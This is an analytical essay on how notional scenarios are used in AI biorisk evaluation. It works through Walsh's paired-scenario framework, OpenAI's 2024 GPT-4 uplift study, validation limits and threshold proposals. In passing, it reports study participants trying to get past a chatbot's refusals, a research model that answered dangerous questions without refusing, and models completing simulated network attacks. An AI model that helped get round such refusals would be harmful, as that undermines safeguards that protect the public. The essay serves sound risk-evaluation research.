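# Notional Scenarios in Biorisk Evaluation of AI: What They Can and Cannot Show

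## What a notional scenario is and why biorisk analysts use one

A notional scenario is an invented account of an event, used as input to a risk analysis. In work on biological risk, or biorisk, the event is usually a deliberate attack with a pathogen or toxin. The account specifies who attempts the attack, what skills and money they have, what stages the attack goes through, and how it ends. The analyst does not present the scenario as a prediction, but applies a framework to it, which is a fixed procedure for turning a description of an attack into a statement about risk.

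Since about 2023, analysts have used notional scenarios to ask whether artificial intelligence helps attackers. They worry that chatbots built on large language models may give more people access to biological knowledge and planning help, and that specialised design tools trained on biological data may extend what expert groups can do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that both concerns came up at a meeting of more than 50 specialists in Washington in June 2025. It also concludes that many of the most consequential pathways "remain speculative".

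In *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, Walsh (2024) proposed a quantitative and a qualitative framework for the question and exercised both on notional scenarios. Exercising a framework means running it on chosen inputs to see what it produces. This is less demanding than validating it, which requires checking its outputs against observations that could have contradicted them.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010) defines a scenario in its risk lexicon as a hypothetical situation, and calls a scenario that has occurred an "incident". By that definition every scenario is imaginary, but calling one "notional" also warns readers that the values in it may be placeholders. Walsh applies the word to a death toll picked for simplicity and to a table of difficulty ratings based only on Walsh's judgement.

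A hospital's power supply offers a harmless example of how a notional scenario differs from a forecast, a historical case and a worst case, which people confuse with it. In a notional scenario, a planner might suppose that a 200-bed hospital loses mains power at two o'clock on a January morning and that one of its two generators fails to start. A forecast would make a claim about the future, such as a 3% chance of an outage longer than an hour next winter, and after enough winters anyone could check the forecaster's accuracy. A historical case would be an outage that took place, as recorded in the maintenance log. For a worst case, the planner would have both generators fail in the coldest week of the year with every bed full, choosing these events for their severity without saying how likely they are.

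A tabletop exercise also needs an invented story, but it uses the story to give participants practice, whereas a risk analyst wants a statement about risk. In the exercise, managers sit round a table, someone announces that the lights have gone out, and each manager explains what they would do next. The US standards institute NIST, whose definition the German research organisation Fraunhofer lists alongside other official ones, treats the story as a catalyst that prompts responses from the participants.

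### Risk as a list of triplets

What an analyst does with a scenario depends on what "risk" means, and the definition that Walsh uses goes back to two engineers who drew many of their examples from nuclear power. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, broke the idea into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a risk triplet, made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequence, and the risk is the whole list of them:

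$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, c_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

Here $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ its probability and $c_i$ its consequence. The nuclear power industry and its US regulator have made particular use of this definition, as the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014) notes.

Kaplan and Garrick preferred to describe risk as "probability *and* consequence" rather than the common shorthand, probability *times* consequence. They argued that a single number can't adequately convey a risk. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths is plainly different from the certainty of one death, but multiplying gives one expected death in both cases. Walsh's quantitative example multiplies the two, so it loses information in the way they warned about.

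Kaplan and Garrick also had to explain how an event that has never happened can have a probability. They answered that a probability measures someone's state of knowledge. If you are as confident that an event will happen as you are of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, your probability for the event is 0.632. This lets an analyst assign a probability to a one-off attack, but that probability depends on what the analyst knows. They describe a man in Los Angeles who didn't know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said there was no risk in reaching in for his letters, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed.

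DHS takes the same view of terrorism, and adds that a subjective probability will approach the observed frequency as data accumulate. Nuclear plants do produce such data. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of an unplanned turbine shutdown, for which an analyst can combine one plant's operating record with those of similar plants. There is no comparable set of cases for biological attacks, so the estimated probability tends to stay close to the analyst's initial judgement.

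Each scenario on the 1981 paper's list is a category, such as "pipe break", which covers breaks of many sizes. An invented attack has to be treated the same way. A story specified down to the day and the street has almost no chance of coming true exactly as written, so its probability is meaningful only if the story represents a family of similar attacks. The breadth of that family depends on the writer.

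### The scenario and its twin

To bring in AI, Walsh pairs every scenario with a second version in which the attacker also uses an AI system. This version has its own probability and consequence. The comparison of interest is between the two versions, much as a drug trial compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not.

Walsh's rule is that AI raises risk when the probability or the consequence goes up and the other does not go down by more. "By more" needs a little care, because a probability and a death toll come in different units, and even percentages can mislead. Say that AI doubles an attacker's chance of success, a rise of 100%, while the expected harm falls by two thirds, or 67%. The fall looks smaller than the rise. Yet twice the probability times a third of the harm is only two thirds of the original risk. For anyone who multiplies the two terms, then, the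 safe form of the rule is that AI raises risk when the twin's product is larger:

$$p_{ai} \times c_{ai} > p_i \times c_i$$

In practice the two terms also affect each other. A choice that would make an illness more severe may make the whole plan harder to carry out, and severe or unusual illness may bring a stronger public-health response that limits the harm. Walsh therefore allows that a comparison may need simplifying assumptions under which only one term changes, and states two. The first is that the twins go through the same steps, because Walsh judged in June 2024 that AI tools could not yet reliably replace a step. The second is that they reach similar consequences until someone proves otherwise. An analyst who reuses the framework now would have to reassess the first assumption, because it depends on what the tools could do in 2024.

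These assumptions make the comparison clean, but the scenario writer simply states that the two groups are alike, whereas an experimenter has to make them alike, usually by assigning people at random.

### What goes into a scenario

A threat actor is a person, group or state that might carry out an attack. The actor profile lists the skills, money, time, equipment and aims that the scenario assumes the actor has. *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology* (LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues, 2024), written for a US intelligence office, contains seven vignettes, each titled by its actor: a "dabbler", a disgruntled graduate student, terrorists and, in the remaining four, nation states. The choice of actor matters because the same tool does different things for different people. A dabbler may lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn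 by doing and find hard to write down, while a state programme can hire people who have it.

A scenario divides an attack into an ordered set of steps, from idea to release, called the attack chain. Walsh uses five: ideation, acquisition, production, weaponization and deployment. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, groups similar steps into a planning phase and a physical phase, and cautions that in real life they can repeat, run backwards or come in a different order. The chain is a simplification, but it lets an analyst specify which steps AI is supposed to make easier. For example, the claim that AI makes planning easier but leaves production as hard as before is easier to dispute or test than the claim that AI makes attacks easier.

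The baseline is the situation without the AI system, and uplift is the improvement in an actor's performance that comes from having it. The baseline usually includes other tools, such as a search engine and a library or last year's chatbot, and a new model's uplift will differ depending on which tools those are. The Federation of American Scientists reported that weak evaluations and patchy biological data make credible baselines hard to set.

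Uplift is also narrower than risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes it as an increase in an individual's knowledge or skills. Someone can learn a lot about one stage and still fail at the next. However capable attackers become, the yearly harm still depends on the attempt rate, which is the number of attacks of a given kind that people try each year. Walsh first introduces $p_i$ as the probability that a scenario occurs, then treats it as the likelihood that somebody completes all five steps. To get from the second quantity to the first, an analyst needs to know how often people attempt the attack.

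### Why the cases are invented

Analysts have very few real attacks to study instead of notional scenarios. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that natural outbreaks happen all the time, while deliberate events "have been rare". Walsh names three: the Rajneeshee group's contamination of salad bars in the United States in 1984, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's attempts with anthrax in 1993, and the anthrax letters of 2001. Nobody could compute a meaningful rate from so few cases with such different perpetrators. They also predate today's AI systems by decades, so even a perfect account of them would inform only the no-AI half of each pair.

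Scientists normally run experiments to get missing data, but here the experiment could itself cause the harm. An AI design tool outputs predictions, and testing a prediction about a pathogen would mean making the pathogen. Because biological agents can multiply and spread from person to person, a small laboratory mistake could have very large consequences. Walsh argues for a norm that nobody should create agents that a tool predicts to be highly pathogenic *solely* to learn how good the tool's predictions are. The argument seems right, but such a norm rules out the most direct check on what a scenario assumes about AI. Walsh considers substitute measures but doubts that the relevant scientific and policy communities would easily agree on them. Walsh also suggests writing the tool's capability into the analysis as a clearly stated assumption, which makes the analysis a notional scenario.

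Intelligence agencies publish little of what they know about people seeking biological weapons, which further limits the evidence available to analysts. The committee behind the National Academies study saw no classified information and described its report as "not intended to be a threat assessment". Analysts can publish and debate an invented case without exposing an intelligence source and, if the case describes only general stages, without giving anyone instructions for an attack. However, outside readers cannot tell how closely the invented attacker resembles the ones that governments watch.

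Executive Order 14110 on AI (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. It also told the Secretary of Defense to commission a National Academies study of how AI can increase biosecurity risks. Walsh proposed the two frameworks with the second request in mind. Axios (2024, *DHS*) reported that the Homeland Security assessment reached the White House in April 2024 and became public in June.

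President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). The National Academies study continued, with the Defense Department as sponsor, and Fuller (2025) announced its findings that March in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*. The committee excluded general-purpose chatbots, so it did not examine much of what worries the public about AI and biological weapons.

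Demand for assessments has also outlasted the order. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) urged the United States to invest in evaluating AI models. The Congressional Research Service reports that, as of mid-November 2026, Congress had enacted no law creating broad regulatory powers over AI. One of the options it lists for Congress is a bill that would have the next biodefense threat assessment cover the risks of engineering biology. Whoever carries out these assessments will face the same shortage of real cases and will probably have to invent some.

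An invented scenario will always produce some result. Suppose that in a pair of scenarios, AI raises the risk of an attack. Part of that result may rest on something researchers measured, such as how much better people did on a test when they had a chatbot. The rest follows from the actor, steps, baseline and death toll that the writer chose, and another writer could have chosen differently. Any conclusion an analyst draws from a notional scenario therefore raises the question of which parts rest on evidence and which on the writer's choices.

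## A worked example: Walsh's paired scenarios

In June 2024 Walsh applied the triplet framework to a pair of scenarios and calculated 500 deaths without a chatbot and 1,700 with one. The calculation, which is short enough to check line by line, takes one input from an experiment and assumes the rest.

The first version of *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, from the start of 2024, had no such calculation. Walsh compared a lone attacker who had a search engine with one who also had a chatbot, and thought it reasonable to assume that the chatbot raised the chance of getting through the planning stage. But nobody knew by how much, so a risk manager could not judge whether the increase mattered. For the June version, Walsh took the missing figures from a study by OpenAI.

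### The experiment

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 31, 2024) describes a test of whether GPT-4 gives people better access to information about biological threats than the internet alone. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned 25 people from each group to use only the internet, and gave the other 25 GPT-4 as well.

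OpenAI gave the experts a research version of the model that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get past its refusals. If the experts gained more than the students, the study can't show whether the reason was their training or their model.

The standard version was equivalent to gpt-4-0613, a snapshot from June 2023, and neither version could browse the web or use other tools. Any figure Walsh derives from the study therefore describes help from a system now more than three years old. Walsh had already warned in the first version of the paper that studies of this kind were unlikely to keep pace with AI.

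Biosecurity specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote one task for each of five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Participants answered in writing and spent about 20 to 30 minutes on each task. An expert marked the answers without knowing who had used the model, and a second expert confirmed the marks. The accuracy score ran from 1 to 10, with 10 for an answer that included every key step. Anyone who missed an early step got no points for the more advanced steps that depended on it.

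OpenAI also gave each task a different biological agent and process so that nobody could combine the five answers into a plan for one weapon. This was a sensible precaution, but it is a problem for anyone who later wants to multiply the scores.

### Did the chatbot help?

With GPT-4, mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Completeness, or how much of the necessary detail an answer contained, was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 points higher for students. OpenAI saw no clear effect on how original the answers were, how long people took or how hard they found the tasks. It concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that none of the differences was statistically significant.

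A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large, where "rarely" usually means less than 5% of the time. OpenAI ran a separate test for each measure, task and group. With that many tests, a few results will probably fall under 5% by chance, so the company applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With ten tests, for instance, each result would have to fall under 0.5%. No difference was significant after this correction, and a second type of test gave the same answer. On almost every task, more people scored 8 or higher with the model than without it, but these differences weren't significant either.

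According to a footnote, the difference would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy, which would have required no correction for multiple comparisons. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should have run that test. In his view, the correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report the one that happens to work, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. He added that 25 people per group is a small sample, and that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none.

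The last two points are hard to dispute, and OpenAI wrote that the study could detect only very large effects. The objection to the correction also seems mostly right, although it would be stronger if the company had named total accuracy as its main measure beforehand. Marcus's comparison of the experts' results to coin flips is less convincing. The experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and five coins all land heads only once in 32 tries on average. But the same 50 people did every task. If a few unusually able biologists happened to be in the GPT-4 group, they would have raised its scores on all five, so the results are weaker evidence than five independent coin flips would be.

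That March, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) noted that the study's gaps in score could have been statistically significant with many more participants. Walsh also criticised the company for writing about uplift in "threat creation" when it had measured only access to information. Three months later, Walsh used the same scores as a stand-in for the chance of carrying out an attack.

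### From scores to deaths

The five steps in Walsh's attack chain match the five tasks, under slightly different names. Walsh treats the accuracy score on each task as a proxy for the probability that the attacker completes the matching step. On a ten-point scale, a score of 4 would become a 40% chance.

The next stage is a Monte Carlo simulation, a method that repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run draws a value for every step and multiplies the five together, because the attacker has to succeed at all of them:

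$$P = p_{\text{ideation}} \times p_{\text{acquisition}} \times p_{\text{production}} \times p_{\text{weaponization}} \times p_{\text{deployment}}$$

Walsh did this 10,000 times for each scenario. The average overall chance of success came to 0.005, or 1 in 200, without the chatbot and 0.017, or about 1 in 59, with it. Walsh then multiplied each by a notional toll of 100,000 deaths:

$$0.005 \times 100{,}000 = 500 \qquad\qquad 0.017 \times 100{,}000 = 1{,}700$$

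The figure of 1,700 deaths per scenario is an average over imagined attempts. In the calculation, of every 59 attempts with a chatbot, roughly 58 kill nobody and one kills 100,000 people.

On these figures, the chatbot multiplies the risk by 3.4 and adds 1,200 expected deaths. The two probabilities have only three decimal places, so rounding alone would allow any ratio from about 3.0 to 3.9.

### How a mild uplift becomes a threefold rise

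A study with no statistically significant result can still lead to a tripling of estimated risk, largely because small gains compound when multiplied. Suppose, for simplicity, that all five steps are equally hard. An overall chance of 0.005 then requires a chance of about 0.35 at each step, and an overall chance of 0.017 requires about 0.44. These correspond to scores of 3.5 and 4.4 points, and the gap of 0.9 is almost the same as the 0.88 points that OpenAI measured for experts.

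Going from 0.35 to 0.44 makes each step about 28% more likely to succeed, which sounds modest. Over five steps it becomes

$$1.28^5 \approx 3.4$$

From the same starting level, the students' gain of 0.25 points would have raised the overall chance by a factor of only 1.4. So whether the result looks alarming can depend on which participants represent the attacker.

The other part of the explanation is that the two analyses answer different questions. OpenAI tested whether chance could plausibly account for the gap in scores. Walsh's simulation assumes the gap is real and calculates what would follow. A finding that the gap could be due to chance is therefore consistent with an estimate of 3.4 times the risk, but anyone who quotes that estimate needs to say that it assumes the gap is real.

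The 10,000 runs don't help determine whether the gap is real. They make the simulated average more precise, but the scores still come from the same small groups of people, and a new set of participants might have produced a different gap. If the simulation draws the five steps independently, its average will approach the product of the five average values, which can be calculated without a simulation.

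Uncertainty about the gap compounds just as the gap does. If, for illustration, the true gain could be anywhere from 0 to 1.8 points per task, twice the gap worked out above, the multiplier could be anywhere from 1 (no effect) to about 8. The real range would have to come from the individual scores. An analyst who had them could redraw the participants as well as the steps in every run, and report a range of multipliers instead of a single average.

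Marcus got an even larger multiplier from the same study by counting people instead of averaging scores. On the formulation task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored 8 or more, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. Marcus described the group with GPT-4 as four times more likely to succeed, based on this difference of three people.

### What a score can stand for

The calculations so far treat a score as a probability, which seems to be the weakest part of the exercise. A score measures how much of a correct answer someone wrote down. If only four of the ten turns in a driver's written directions are right, the driver will almost certainly never reach the destination, rather than reaching it 40% of the time.

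OpenAI similarly says that, in principle, only a 10 on its scale indicates that the person would have completed the step. Outside the ideation task, very few people scored even 9. If Walsh had used the share of participants who scored 10 as the probability, the overall chance of success would have been close to zero in both scenarios, and the ratio between two such small numbers would have meant very little.

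The bottom of the scale is also awkward, because it starts at 1 rather than 0. If scores are divided by ten, even a person with the lowest possible mark on all five tasks has a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing the attack. Multiplied by the notional toll, that comes to one expected death.

Other features of the study could make the scores too low. In the *Bulletin*, Walsh observed that a participant who made an early mistake and got everything else right would score about the same as one who knew nothing. An early mistake would ruin a plan if the attacker never noticed it, but real attackers can go back and correct their mistakes. They can also work in groups for months, while each participant worked alone in a session of at most five hours.

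The five scores also come from tasks involving five different agents. The *Bulletin* article describes the study as using just one threat scenario, which does not fit OpenAI's account of how it separated the tasks. No participant planned an attack from beginning to end, so multiplying the five scores gives the chance of completing a composite attack, with each step taken from a different attack.

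Being able to write a plan is also different from being able to carry it out. OpenAI cautions that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat, and it did not test any physical work. Later trials show that written and practical results can differ widely. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices without them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that 5.2% of novices with models completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

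An analyst who put those laboratory rates into the framework would conclude that AI *lowers* risk, but would have even less reason to believe it, because the two groups' results differed by one person. The gap between results on paper and in the laboratory also may not last. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) re-examined the trial's transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice on points that 2026 models get right more often.

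Some errors in the scores would not affect the multiplier. Suppose the true chance at each step is a tenth of what the score suggests, both with and without the chatbot. The overall chances would then be 100,000 times smaller, and the expected deaths would fall to almost nothing, but the multiplier would still be 3.4. It changes only if the scores are off by different factors in the two scenarios. That could easily happen, for example if a chatbot improves what people write more than what they can do. OpenAI suspected something like this in its results for completeness, since language models tend to produce long answers full of relevant detail, while people searching the internet don't always write down everything they find.

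### The toll and the attempt

The notional toll affects the results in an uneven way. Writing $C$ for the toll, which is the same in both scenarios, the ratio and the difference are

$$\frac{p_{ai}\,C}{p_i\,C} = \frac{0.017}{0.005} = 3.4 \qquad\qquad p_{ai}\,C - p_i\,C = 0.012\,C$$

The toll cancels out of the ratio, but the difference is proportional to it. Only the middle row of the table below uses Walsh's toll.

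| Notional toll | Expected deaths without the chatbot | Expected deaths with the chatbot | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 1,700 | 3.4 | 1,200 |
| 10,000,000 | 50,000 | 170,000 | 3.4 | 120,000 |

Someone can use the ratio to judge whether a chatbot makes an attack relatively more dangerous, but weighing the cost of a safeguard against the lives it might save requires the difference. That difference depends on a death toll Walsh picked for simplicity, and the experiment provides no evidence on whether it should be 1.2 deaths or 120,000.

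The toll cancels only because Walsh assumes it is the same in both scenarios. Walsh defends this assumption by arguing that researchers could in theory find any design an AI tool might propose, given enough rounds of conventional engineering. A particular attacker may not have time for enough rounds, but an equal toll is still a fairly natural starting point for a chatbot that mainly supplies existing information. The chatbot would also still increase the risk unless the toll with it were more than 70% lower, below about 29,000. If the toll with the chatbot doubled instead, the ratio would be 6.8.

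Every run of the simulation also begins with someone who has already decided to attack, so the results are in deaths per scenario, not deaths per year. If there were one such attempt each century, for example, the figures would be 5 and 17 expected deaths a year. The ratio would still be 3.4, as long as the chatbot didn't change the number of attempts.

### Walsh's case for the exercise

Walsh warns that the number of assumptions may restrict the framework's use in quantitative assessments, and does not offer 1,700 deaths as an estimate of the real danger. The first version of the paper contained nearly the same warning. Elsewhere in that version, Walsh went further, arguing that readers should not expect a quantitative understanding of AI's effect on biorisk to be achievable, because characterising the tools fully would mean making dangerous agents, which Walsh opposed. In the June version,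 which includes the simulation, Walsh adds that the framework should nonetheless provide "a valuable basis for discussion".

That defence works better for the formula than for the numbers. A discussion that opened with "1,700 deaths" would begin from a toll nobody estimated and a chatbot years out of date, and the figure is much easier to repeat than the assumptions behind it. The formula is more useful because people who disagree have to say which input they dispute. An official who finds a toll of 100,000 absurd can replace it with 100, which lowers the number of deaths but leaves the multiplier for AI's effect unchanged. A laboratory scientist who believes written advice makes no difference to production or weaponization can remove the chatbot's 28% gain from those two steps. In the simplified version with five equal steps, this lowers the multiplier from 3.4 to about 2.1.

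## What exercising a framework shows and what it leaves untested

Running a framework on invented cases can reveal whether it contradicts itself, and which of its inputs matter or are missing. For example, an official who changes Walsh's toll from 100,000 deaths to 100 can see how the answer changes, but not whether either answer is right. There is a good argument that no invented case can show whether a framework's answers match the world, but it assumes that analysts have nothing to check those answers against, which is mostly but not entirely true.

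### Checking for contradictions

Some mistakes in a framework show up whatever figures the analyst uses. For example, the framework should find that AI has no effect if both versions of a scenario have identical inputs, and adding a step that the attacker must complete shouldn't raise the chance of success. Walsh's rule that one term must not fall "by more" than the other rises has a mistake of this kind, and an invented example in which one term fell by two-thirds and the other doubled was enough to reveal it.

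Walsh's qualitative framework has a similar problem. It uses ratings of low, medium and high in place of probabilities. For an unskilled attacker, Walsh rates the time, cost, knowledge and resources that each step takes, and the safeguards in the way, and then gives the step a relative probability of success. Walsh rates deployment as harder than acquisition on four of these five factors and equal on the fifth, yet gives deployment the higher probability. This may be a slip, or Walsh may have considered something that the five ratings leave out. Readers can't tell which, because Walsh states no rule for getting from the ratings to the probability. Without a rule, a second analyst with the same ratings could also assign a different probability.

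Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, would reserve the word "valid" for roughly this achievement. They call a model valid if it is internally consistent and has no detectable flaws. They were writing about computer models of groundwater and rock chemistry, which US agencies were using to judge whether a proposed nuclear waste site would be safe. The agencies meant more by the word. The US Department of Energy, for example, took validation to mean establishing that a model reflects how the real world behaves. Oreskes and colleagues preferred "confirmation" for a comparison with observations, because a match supports a model without proving it.

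### Finding the inputs that matter

Oreskes and colleagues thought models were mainly useful for guiding further study. By changing one input at a time, a modeller can find out where better data would make the most difference.

Walsh's second pair of scenarios compares an attacker who improves a biological design by conventional engineering, through repeated cycles of designing, building, testing and learning, with one who has an AI tool propose the designs. If everything else is equal, AI matters only by reducing the number of cycles, so the analyst needs to know how many it saves. Walsh looked for that number and concluded that the published literature could not supply it.

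The scenario made it harder to mistake one team's result for a measure of uplift. The team had reported that machine learning gave a nearly 29-fold improvement over a traditional method. But the team had spent more than 12 months developing the machine-learning method, and nobody had counted how many conventional cycles would fit into a year or how many it would take to match the machine-learning result. The version of the method that did best on one task also did worst on a second, very similar task.

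How important an input appears in an exercise still depends on the values the analyst starts with. When the steps' probabilities are multiplied together, a step with a 90% chance of success can improve by a factor of only about 1.1, while a step with a 5% chance could improve by a factor of 20. Walsh suggested that AI's effects on acquisition, production and weaponization may matter more than its effects on ideation. This follows from Walsh's rating of those three steps as unlikely to succeed and ideation as likely to succeed. An exercise also can't reveal the importance of an input that nobody thought to include.

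### Why a plausible answer is not a test

The framework turns inputs chosen by the analyst into an output. That output supports the framework only if some observation could have contradicted it, and there is no record of comparable attacks to check it against. Walsh's figures of 500 and 1,700 deaths would have been the same whether chatbots are useless or decisive for real attackers, as long as OpenAI's 100 participants had written the same answers.

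Even a matching record would prove less than it seems to. Oreskes and colleagues imagine an author who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. A visitor who finds the author at home can't conclude that it is raining, because the author may have decided to work in fine weather. In the same way, a correct prediction doesn't show that the model behind it is right, since other models could have made the same prediction. Walsh's result has many possible sources:

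$$0.017 \times 100{,}000 = 0.17 \times 10{,}000 = 0.0017 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}700$$

Someone who knew that the true average was 1,700 deaths per attempt still could not tell which of these was correct, because an analyst could have the chance of success ten times too high and the death toll ten times too low, and the errors would cancel.

A model can also fit past data and still predict the future poorly. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five groundwater studies in which researchers checked earlier forecasts. None of the models had predicted accurately.

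One could object that this standard is too strict. If nobody can ever prove a model of an open system true, then biorisk frameworks are no worse off than models of rivers. Modellers disagree about what validation requires. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists considered it essential, others considered it impossible, and some thought a model could only be *in*validated. *Validation of population-based disease simulation models* takes a more practical view, treating validation as continually gathering evidence that supports a model's intended use.

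But biorisk frameworks do badly by the gentler standard too, because they lack evidence from outside the model. Climate modellers can start a model from past conditions, run it forward and compare the result with what happened next. *The state of macro-energy systems research* explains that this is harder for models of energy systems, which include human decisions, because the modeller would need to know what information each decision-maker had at the time. An analyst who tried to test a biorisk framework this way on the case of Aum Shinrikyo would face the same difficulty.

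*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, lists validation among the field's unanswered questions. Waiting for a record of attacks to test the models against would defeat the purpose of the analysis, which is to help prevent attacks.

### What the absence of attacks rules out

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that there is little data on harm from AI to check a risk model against. They make an exception for biological weapons, where the lack of recent attacks "sets an upper bound".

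It is easy to work out a rough version of that bound. Take an attack as deadly as the one in Walsh's scenario, which kills 100,000 people, and count 25 years without one. If $N$ is the number of attempts each year and $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, there will be $N \times P$ successes a year on average. Assuming that they occur at random and at a steady rate, the chance of 25 years without any is $e^{-25NP}$. For that chance to be at least 5%,

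$$N \times P \le \frac{-\ln 0.05}{25} \approx 0.12$$

or about one success every eight years. A framework that implied one success a year would be in serious trouble, since the chance of 25 quiet years would then be less than one in a billion. So an observation can contradict a biorisk framework after all, as long as the framework gives a number of attacks per year. Walsh's gives deaths per attempt, which leaves the quiet years nothing to contradict.

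The bound also applies only to the product of the number of attempts a year and the chance that each succeeds. Walsh's chance of success without a chatbot, 0.005, is compatible with up to 24 attempts a year, and a chance ten times higher is compatible with up to 2.4. The evidence therefore fits both the view that such attacks are easy but rarely tried and the view that people often try and nearly always fail.

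The evidence on the effect of AI is much weaker. People have had access to capable chatbots for only about four years, and four quiet years give a bound of 0.75 successes a year, six times looser. They are also almost no evidence on whether chatbots multiply the risk by 3.4, as Walsh calculated. Suppose, for illustration, that there would be one successful attack a century without chatbots and 3.4 with them. The chance of four quiet years is 96% in the first case and 87% in the second, so observing them barely helps to distinguish the two. It would take about 125 quiet years to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1, and today's chatbots would be out of use long before then.

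### Testing one step at a time

Researchers can't safely test a whole attack, but they can test some steps with harmless stand-ins, such as ordinary laboratory tasks that need similar skills. Such tests could show that an analyst is wrong to assume that chatbots make production 28% more likely to succeed. In the laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, novices with language models did no better than those without, a result that should make the analyst reconsider.

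*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that written or computer-based tasks may be poor stand-ins for laboratory work. Even the planning step, which involves no physical work, is hard to test well. Before releasing the AI model Beam, its developers compared how much Beam and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped novices with planning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the trial as "one piece of evidence" and, because of the small sample and an outlier, concludes only that neither model gave novices material help. Both problems are also reasons to doubt that conclusion.

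Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before other researchers run trials of AI's effect on cyberattack skills. Biorisk analysts could do the same for harmless laboratory tasks. If a framework's predictions for several steps held up, analysts would have more reason to trust its inputs for those steps. But the tests wouldn't show whether one group could do all the steps in succession, and no laboratory task can test whether someone would decide to attack.

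### A threshold that became a list of gaps

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to get from a framework to a number that companies could use. They wanted a common minimum threshold, a level of AI ability at which every company would have to add safeguards. For misuse, they calculated expected yearly harm as

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where $h$ is the average harm from a successful attack. They applied this to cyberattacks and to biological attacks. For biology, the scenario most relevant to the minimum threshold had a novice with basic scientific training attack civilians with a known agent.

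In biology, they could not reach a threshold. They assigned no values to attempts or harm, and found no adequate source for the chance of success. The table below summarises the difference.

| Input | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Breach and incident reports, though incomplete | Almost no sophisticated modern attempts to count |
| Chance of completing every step | Repeated trials on a simulated network | No observed cases, and no test that is both standardised and complete |
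| Harm per success | Loss surveys and breach costs | A hypothetical number of casualties |

They described the evidence that was missing. They needed a test that covers the whole attack chain, that independent groups accept, and that current models don't already pass almost perfectly. No existing test had all of these properties, and none of the candidates measured delivery specifically. They also needed specialists' estimates of how much AI helps at each step, relative to an explicit baseline. The most important estimates would be for the steps that depend on physical work and tacit knowledge, because a large gain in planning may hardly matter if the attacker still can't carry out those steps.

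Anterola and colleagues call this a diagnosis rather than a failure of the method, which seems fair. A funder could use their list to decide what research to pay for next. But filling in the list would not validate the framework. They write that the model "cannot be back-tested against outcomes that do not exist", and that its numbers would remain structured expert judgements however carefully analysts collected them.

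For cyberattacks, they did propose a threshold. A company would add safeguards once its model could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network at least some of the time, under fixed test conditions. No model released before 2026 had done so. Of two models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

The cyber figures, however, are weakly supported. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. The team then chose values for ten types of attack so that the losses would add up to $500 billion, so the matching total is not evidence for the values. Oreskes and colleagues called agreement that modellers get by adjusting inputs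 "forced empirical adequacy".

Anterola and colleagues say the proposed cyber threshold would stand even if those dollar estimates of harm changed, because it is based on the observed change from no complete attacks to some. So even with far better data, the usable threshold came from a pass-or-fail test, and the harm calculation helped explain why passing mattered.

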